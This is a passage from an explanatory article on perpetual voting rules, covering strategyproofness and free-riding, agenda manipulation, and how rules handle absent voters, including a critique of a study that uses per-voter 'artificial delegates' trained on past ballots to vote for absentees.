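2. Adding an approval for an option the voter dislikes either changes nothing or makes that option win.
3. Either way, the voter still dislikes the winner.

Phragmén has this property because dropping an approval only removes some of the sets of voters who could share the load for a losing option, and the set that produced the winning score is still available. Under Equal Shares, dropping an approval can make the losing option more expensive for its remaining supporters but doesn't change the cost of other options.

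The property also holds for weighted approval methods, since they fix the weights before the round begins. Perpetual Quota does not fix its weights in advance, and it fails even the weaker standard. Suppose five voters choose between a and b in each of the first four rounds. Voter 1 wants a, voter 2 wants b, and the other three approve both, so a and b win two rounds each. In round 5, voter 1 wants b, voter 2 wants a, and the other three want c. Those three have had more wins than their quota, so their weight is 0. Voters 1 and 2 each have weight 1.4, so a and b tie, and a wins the tie-break.

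If voter 1 also approves c, their support rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and their weight from 1.4 to 2. Options b and c then both score 2, and b wins the tie. Voter 1 turns a loss into a win by falsely approving c, a popular option that had no chance of winning without their approval.

Online strategyproofness suits voters who care mainly about today's decision or know nothing about later ones. It does not prevent free-riding, which benefits the voter in a later round. Borodin and Lueger show this for Equal Shares with three voters and four rounds, where each voter has a budget of 1 and each decision costs 3/4. All three want the same option in the first three rounds and different options in the fourth. If they vote honestly, each has 1/4 left after three rounds, so nobody can afford the fourth decision. If voter 3 hides their approval in rounds 2 and 3, the other two pay for those decisions. Voter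 3 then has 3/4 left, buys the fourth decision alone and likes all four winners instead of three.

In the honest case, Borodin and Lueger let the rule stop without choosing a fourth winner. A real group would need another method for that round, and they leave open whether any such method preserves online strategyproofness.

### How much can one liar cost a group?

Guarantees such as PJR, which gives agreeing groups a proportional number of wins, depend on the ballots voters submit. One false ballot can make a group look divided and reduce the number of wins it is guaranteed. Borodin and Lueger call this damage the "price of manipulability".

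Suppose five of 20 voters agree in 40 rounds. PJR guarantees them 40 × 5/20 = 10 decisions. If one of them lies and no longer appears to agree with the others, the remaining four are still guaranteed eight. The loss grows with the number of rounds, so over 400 rounds the guarantee could fall from 100 decisions to 80. Smaller groups lose a larger share of their guarantee, and a pair could lose half.

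Borodin and Lueger add one decision back because the liar must have gained a win, but that win adds nothing to the group's total if another member of the group also wins that round. The argument does hold for justified representation, which guarantees a group only one win. A liar who gains from lying must have at least one win, which satisfies the guarantee for any group they belong to.

If many voters lie, the only protection left is each person's own claim to T/n decisions, rounded down. Over 200 rounds, five of 20 voters who really agree with each other every time could get ten decisions instead of 50. This assumes that no liar does worse than if everyone had been honest, which need not be true when several people lie at once. The figure of ten is also only a worst-case limit, and Borodin and Lueger don't show that any particular rule loses this much.

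### Taking turns

Borodin and Lueger's Serial Dictator avoids these problems. Like Lackner and Maly's Rotating Dictator, it has voters take turns deciding. The two rules differ only in how they choose when the voter whose turn it is approves several options.

The rule is fully strategyproof. A voter's ballot matters only on their own turn, when an honest ballot guarantees that an option they approve wins. The rule would remain strategyproof if the other voters' approvals decided among the options approved by the voter whose turn it is, because no round would affect the next.

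Serial Dictator also comes close to PJR over a long sequence. If T rounds include q complete cycles, each voter has had at least q turns, so a group S has at least q · |S| rounds in which some member approves the winner. Its claim is less than (q + 1) · |S|, so it falls short by fewer than |S| decisions, however long the sequence. For example, five of 20 voters can claim at most 29 decisions in 119 rounds and get at least 25. In 1,019 rounds, they can claim at most 254 and get at least 250.

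In a short sequence, a gap of this size can leave a group with nothing. For example, if 20 voters make two decisions and the ten who always agree come last in the order, those ten are entitled to one decision but may get none.

### Can a proportional rule be strategyproof?

For committee elections, Dominik Peters proved with the help of a computer that no rule is both strategyproof and proportional, even under a very weak definition of proportionality. Borodin and Lueger suspect that the same is true when voters decide round by round, but know of no proof. A short argument covers the case of online rules that treat all voters alike. Suppose two voters make two decisions, so that each can claim one win:

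1. If one voter approves only a in round 1 and the other only b, a rule that treats them alike must choose the same option whichever voter wants it. Call that option a.
2. Now suppose that both really want a in round 1 and that they want different things in round 2. The rule must choose a in round 1, because otherwise one of them would finish without a win. One of them then loses round 2 and has one win in total.
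3. If that voter had approved only b in round 1, a would still have won, by step 1. On paper, the voter would have had no wins, so the rule would have had to let them win round 2. They would have liked both winners.

Designing the rule for exactly two rounds doesn't help, since it must still decide round 1 before the round 2 ballots exist. The argument does not cover offline rules, or rules like Serial Dictator that put voters in an order.

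Elkind and colleagues prove that no deterministic offline rule that maximizes the satisfaction of the worst-off voter is strategyproof. If voters may submit blank ballots, all such rules also fail non-obvious manipulability, a much weaker standard that forbids only lies that improve a voter's best or worst possible result. Without blank ballots, a rule that breaks ties by leximin meets this standard.

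### Manipulating the agenda

Whoever decides what the group votes on can influence the results without casting a false ballot. Lackner's requirement, called independence of uncontroversial decisions, is meant to limit this. Under it, adding a round in which exactly one option has everyone's approval must not change the results of the other rounds, wherever in the sequence it is added.

Phragmén fails this test with only two voters. If voter 1 approves a and voter 2 approves b in each of two rounds, and ties go to a, then a wins the first round and b wins the second. Adding a round between them in which both voters approve a makes their loads equal, so the last round becomes a tie and a wins all three.

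AV, Equality, Quota and all loss-based methods, including Unit-Cost, satisfy the requirement. PAV, Nash and Reset fail it. Rotating Dictator also fails, because an extra round uses up somebody's turn. Consensus satisfies it only while all the weights are positive.

Lackner and Maly prove that no win-based method can combine this property with simple proportionality. A method that ignores unanimous rounds must multiply a voter's weight by the same factor after each win, so that the ratios between voters stay the same. Repeated multiplication eventually makes the total weight of a large group too small. Suppose each win halves a voter's weight, and in every round four voters want a and one wants b. After three wins for a and one for b, the four supporters of a have a total weight of 4 × 1/8 = 1/2, the same as the lone voter. Option b could therefore win the fifth round on a tie-break, even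 though simple proportionality requires a to win it. With a factor closer to 1, the same problem arises in larger groups.

A rule that passes the test can still be manipulated in other ways. Passing doesn't stop voters from free-riding, as the four friends' dinners show for Unit-Cost, Equality and Quota. The test also doesn't cover trivial decisions on which people disagree. In the dinner example with three people who want French food and two who want Indian, suppose that French food has won the first dinner and the second is a birthday dinner. Indian food would win the birthday dinner under all eight rules that use the history. But an organiser who prefers French food could first hold a vote on French or Indian music, with the same two camps. Indian music would win, and the birthday dinner would then be French.

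### Saving votes openly

Under Casella's storable votes, people can save influence for later without lying, but they give up influence over the current decision when they do. A free-rider gets both the result they want now and extra weight later.

The dinner example shows why a minority has to plan carefully. Suppose the five friends each receive one vote per dinner and can keep what they don't use. If the two who want Indian food save their votes at the first dinner, they have four at the second and can beat the other three. But if the three who want French food expect this, they can win the first dinner with one vote and save the other two. They then have five votes at the second dinner and win again.

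## What happens when voters miss rounds or join late?

The rules and guarantees described so far assume that the same people vote in every round. In real groups, people miss rounds through illness or holidays and leave for new jobs, and sometimes a decision changes who votes. For example, Chandak and colleagues suggest perpetual voting for a department that hires new academics every year. Each new colleague would presumably vote on the next appointment, but the paper's model keeps the set of voters fixed. Approval voting (AV) can handle a changing electorate because it doesn't depend on past rounds, but the other rules need some record for people who were absent.

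The simplest solution is to record a blank ballot, as if the missing voter approved nothing. Shah, Abels and colleagues explain in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) why this distorts Perpetual Consensus, Perpetual Phragmén and Perpetual Quota. For example, suppose four of five friends always want French food, and the fifth, who wants Indian, misses the first 40 dinners.

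Under Consensus, the absent friend gains 1 after each dinner and loses none, so their weight climbs from 1 to 41. The other four also gain 1 after each dinner but lose 5/4 each when French food wins, so their weights fall from 1 to 0 after four dinners. At the fifth, every option scores zero and the tie-breaking order decides. If an American restaurant comes first on the list, it wins, although all four want French food. Everyone then gains 1 and loses none, and the cycle repeats every five dinners. When the absent friend returns, the others have a weight of 1 each, and the friend's choice, Indian food, wins five dinners in a row, the first by 41 to 4.

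Under Phragmén, the four friends who attend the first 40 dinners each have a load of 10 by the end, while the absent fifth friend's load is still 0. When the fifth friend starts attending, their choice, Indian food, wins ten dinners in a row. Indian food has then won exactly a fifth of the first 50 dinners, although the fifth friend attended only ten of them. The other four lose all ten, which is two more than Phragmén's limit on consecutive losses. The limit doesn't apply here because it holds only while loads differ by at most 1.

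Perpetual Quota has the opposite problem. The absent friend's quota stays at 0 but would have reached 8 if they had attended, so the rule understates their fair share. It also understates the others' quotas, because it divides their support by five even though only four are voting. After 40 French dinners, each has 40 wins but a quota of only 32, so each has a weight of zero. If they begin to disagree with one another, their ballots have no effect until their quotas catch up. Shah and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing by the number of voters present, which raises each quota to 40, but the absent friend still gets no credit for the missed rounds.

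Absence also weakens the guarantees for agreeing groups, because one missing member is enough to break the agreement in a round. Suppose five of 20 voters want the same thing in all 40 rounds. PJR and EJR each entitle them to ten decisions. If each of the five misses four rounds (10%), and no two miss the same one, they all agree in only 20 rounds and are entitled to five decisions. EJR+, which also covers groups that nearly agree, would still guarantee one of them at least eight wins. But no rule that decides round by round can always satisfy EJR+, and absences such as illness can't be known in advance.

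### Options for absentees and newcomers

Lackner left open how the rules should treat people who abstain or join late, but wanted newcomers to benefit from the fairness guarantees and abstainers to gain no unfair advantage. Lackner expected each rule to need its own solution, and some rules to have several reasonable ones.

For Consensus, a group could freeze an absent voter's weight and set the price of each decision at the number of voters present. In the dinner example, the price would be 4 while the fifth friend is away. The other four would each pay 1 and gain 1, so their weights would stay at 1. The two approaches lead to very different results when the fifth friend returns:

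| How Consensus treats the 40 missed dinners | Weight on return | Next five dinners |
|---|---|---|
| As losses | 41 | Indian, Indian, Indian, Indian, Indian |
| As if they had not happened for this voter | 1 | French, French, Indian, French, French |

The same figures apply if the fifth friend first joins after 40 dinners. A starting weight of 1 fits Consensus well because the average weight is normally 1. The newcomer gets a proportional share from then on, but no compensation for earlier dinners.

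Resetting returning voters to a weight of 1 would be less sensible. A friend who has just won alone in a group of five has a weight of −3 and could get back to 1 by skipping one dinner. If missed dinners counted as losses, four absences would have the same effect. Freezing voters' weights while they are absent prevents both.

Freezing an absent voter's load doesn't work for Phragmén, because the voter gains an advantage as everyone else's load rises. The group would have to add the average increase to the absent voter's load. A newcomer could start with the average load. If the existing loads differ by at most 1, all loads still do after the newcomer joins, so the limit on dry spells applies to the enlarged group until its membership changes again.

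The right choice also depends on what the decisions are about. Someone who misses a French dinner doesn't have to eat it, so there is little reason to compensate them. But a colleague who is ill when the department picks a new head will have to work with that person for years, so it seems unfair to treat the decision as if it had not happened for them. Elkind and colleagues suggest letting voters give different rounds different importance, for example because they will be abroad for some of them. This could help a group decide which absences deserve compensation, though someone who falls ill unexpectedly may not be able to say what matters to them.

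### Predicting the missing ballots

Shah and colleagues propose filling in the missing ballots instead of changing the rules. Researchers who study turnout in large elections often predict how non-voters would have voted from the choices of similar people. This is less practical for a small committee, and people with similar backgrounds may want different things. In perpetual voting, however, each voter leaves a record of their own choices. Shah and colleagues train a separate model, or "artificial delegate", on each voter's past ballots and let it vote whenever that person is absent.

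The idea of an artificial delegate comes from liquid democracy, in which people can vote themselves or hand their vote to someone they trust. That person may pass it on again, so a few people can end up controlling many votes. An artificial delegate represents only one person and cannot pass the vote on. It votes alongside the people who are present, whereas in Chandak and colleagues' Moral Machine experiment, models cast every ballot.

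The method assumes that every option has known features, such as its cost and feasibility. Each voter divides a total weight of 1 among these features according to their priorities. An option's score is the weighted average of its feature ratings, and the voter approves it if the score, plus some random noise, exceeds a personal threshold. Suppose a voter gives low cost a weight of 0.7 and quality a weight of 0.3, and has a threshold of 0.6. Ignoring the noise, the voter approves an option rated 0.9 for low cost and 0.2 for quality, because it scores 0.69, but not one rated 0.4 for low cost and 0.8 for quality, which scores 0.52.

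The delegate has no direct information about the priorities or the threshold and has to infer them from the record. It assumes that

chance of approval = 1 / (1 + e^(threshold − score)),

and looks for the priorities and threshold that make the voter's past approvals and non-approvals most likely. This is logistic regression with the extra condition that the priorities are not negative and add up to 1. When the voter is absent, the delegate calculates a score for each new option and approves those that reach the estimated threshold.

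### The experiment

The simulation has 20 voters, 14 in one group and six in the other. They make 50 decisions, each with five new options described by five random features. Members of a group have similar but not identical priorities. Shah and colleagues ran 100 simulations with AV, Phragmén, Consensus and Quota under three conditions:

- everyone votes in every round;
- some voters are absent at random, and the rule counts them as approving nothing;
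- some voters are absent at random, and their delegates vote for them.

Absence without delegates generally made outcomes less fair, but the effects differed between rules:

| Rule | Longest dry spell with blank ballots | Gini influence coefficient with blank ballots | Quota compliance with delegates, compared with full turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV | Can improve | Can improve | Similar |
| Phragmén | Longer | Lower | Similar |
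| Consensus | Longer | Higher | Slightly lower |
| Quota | Longer | Higher | Slightly lower |

Performance fell most under Consensus and Quota. Under Phragmén, influence became more equal but usually remained much less equal than under the other two. Few voters fell below their quota under Phragmén, while many exceeded it, which fits the rule's guarantee of a lower quota but not an upper one.

Surprisingly, absence can make AV fairer. Shah and colleagues suggest that the minority sometimes wins because many members of the majority are missing at once. If the groups voted as blocs and everyone missed half the rounds, the six minority voters would outnumber the 14 majority voters in about 2% of rounds, or about once in 50. The gain is small, but one win midway through would cut a 50-round dry spell roughly in half.

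The study is inconsistent about quota compliance. Shah and colleagues say in the introduction that absence reduces it, but their results show that absence generally has little effect, probably because both groups lose a similar share of their voters. They also conclude that delegates improve compliance, although in the results, even with delegates, it is slightly below the full-turnout level for two of the four rules.

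The main claim about delegates has a similar problem. Shah and colleagues write that dry spells and Gini coefficients are typically "significantly better" with delegates than with full turnout. But they add in the same sentence that the averages rise slightly, and higher values are worse on both measures. In the introduction, they report that results with delegates typically don't differ significantly from those with full turnout. They probably meant that delegates do better than partial turnout. The evidence supports the claim that delegates undo most of the harm from absence, but not that they improve on full turnout. A non-significant difference over 100 simulations also doesn't prove that delegates and full turnout are equally fair.

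### When delegates work well

The probability of absence has the clearest effect. With blank ballots, fairness declines quickly as more voters stay away, particularly under Consensus and Quota. With delegates, fairness stays fairly stable until voters miss about half the rounds, then declines because the delegates have too little to learn from. A voter who attends half of the 50 rounds leaves 25 ballots, containing 125 decisions on whether to approve an option. A voter who attends a tenth leaves only five ballots and 25 such decisions, from which the delegate has to estimate five priorities and a threshold.

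Larger electorates have longer dry spells and less equal influence, because it is harder for a single winner to satisfy a wider range of preferences. But the gap between voting with delegates and full turnout narrows as the group grows, perhaps because random absences affect both sides more evenly. More options make outcomes fairer, since voters approve more of them and find common ground more easily. But without delegates, more options also widen the gap in equality of influence between partial and full turnout.

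Outcomes are fairest when polarisation is high and the members of each group want nearly the same things, because the rules can then divide the rounds between two clear camps. They are least fair at intermediate levels, where the majority still dominates but its members disagree too much for one option to satisfy them all. They become somewhat fairer again when the groups are barely distinct. Very small minorities face longer dry spells, although the Gini coefficient hardly changes because their proportional share is small too.

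Shah and colleagues also check how often delegates produce the same winner as either full or partial turnout. Agreement rises with the number of rounds and falls as voters become less consistent or attend less often. The test is generous because when full and partial turnout would elect different options, either counts as a match, so two of the five options are acceptable. It also cannot show that delegates rarely elect options that would have lost without them. If the winner matches full turnout but not partial turnout, this counts as a match even though that option would have lost without delegates, whose purpose is to produce such results.

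### How far the results apply to real groups

The delegates' task is unusually easy in the simulation. The simulated voters add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, which is the same kind of model that the delegates fit to their ballots. The voters' priorities also never change. Real colleagues may change their minds after a discussion, or vote for a candidate because of something that no list of features includes. Shah and colleagues acknowledge these limits.

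Some of the printed details are also inconsistent. The paper gives an approval threshold of 0.05 and reports that voters approve about two of the five options, but scores average 0.5, so nearly every option would pass. The formula for training delegates is another problem, because it fixes how steeply the chance of approval rises with the score, and the slope is very shallow. For a voter who approves two options in five, the best-fitting threshold would be about 0.9, and the delegate would approve very little. The delegates in the experiment evidently did better than that, so the code probably differs from the printed formulas.

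Another favourable assumption is that voters miss rounds at random. In a real department, parents of young children might miss every late meeting, and people who keep losing might stop coming. Some groups would then lose more votes than others, and the delegates would have the least information about the people who most need them. A newcomer has no past ballots, so a delegate could represent them only after they had voted several times or answered questions about their preferences.

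The experiment also leaves out consent. Shah and colleagues reject the view that absent voters have accepted whatever the others decide, since illness or an emergency may have kept them away. But those voters may not accept a computer's guess either. If the delegate wrongly approves a winner that the voter dislikes, the voter gets a bad result and loses weight under Consensus or takes on load under Phragmén. People should at least be able to refuse a delegate, and to correct its ballot afterwards so that the error doesn't affect later rounds. Some might refuse for selfish reasons, because a delegate that approves a sure winner removes the advantage of staying away on purpose.

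Language models could eventually replace the simple feature-based delegates. *Generative AI voting* (2026) considers AI assistants that directly represent people who abstain, and concludes that fair methods of collective choice can withstand the models' biases and inconsistencies. However, those people may not want an assistant to vote for them.

### Electorates that keep changing

No one appears to have published a full theory of perpetual voting with a changing electorate. In 2026, Teh still assumed a fixed set of voters. In their survey, Elkind and colleagues mention separate research in which voters arrive over time, but they don't list changing membership among the main challenges for future work.

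One approach is to keep records for groups instead of individuals. Lackner and colleagues, who study yearly budget votes, measure fairness between "types" of voters, such as the residents of different districts. When someone moves away, the record stays with the district, and a new resident shares in it immediately. A department could do the same for its research areas. But somebody has to define the types, and a group that does well on average may still include a person who always loses. Fairness between types is also difficult to guarantee, according to *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023), a survey of research on budget votes.
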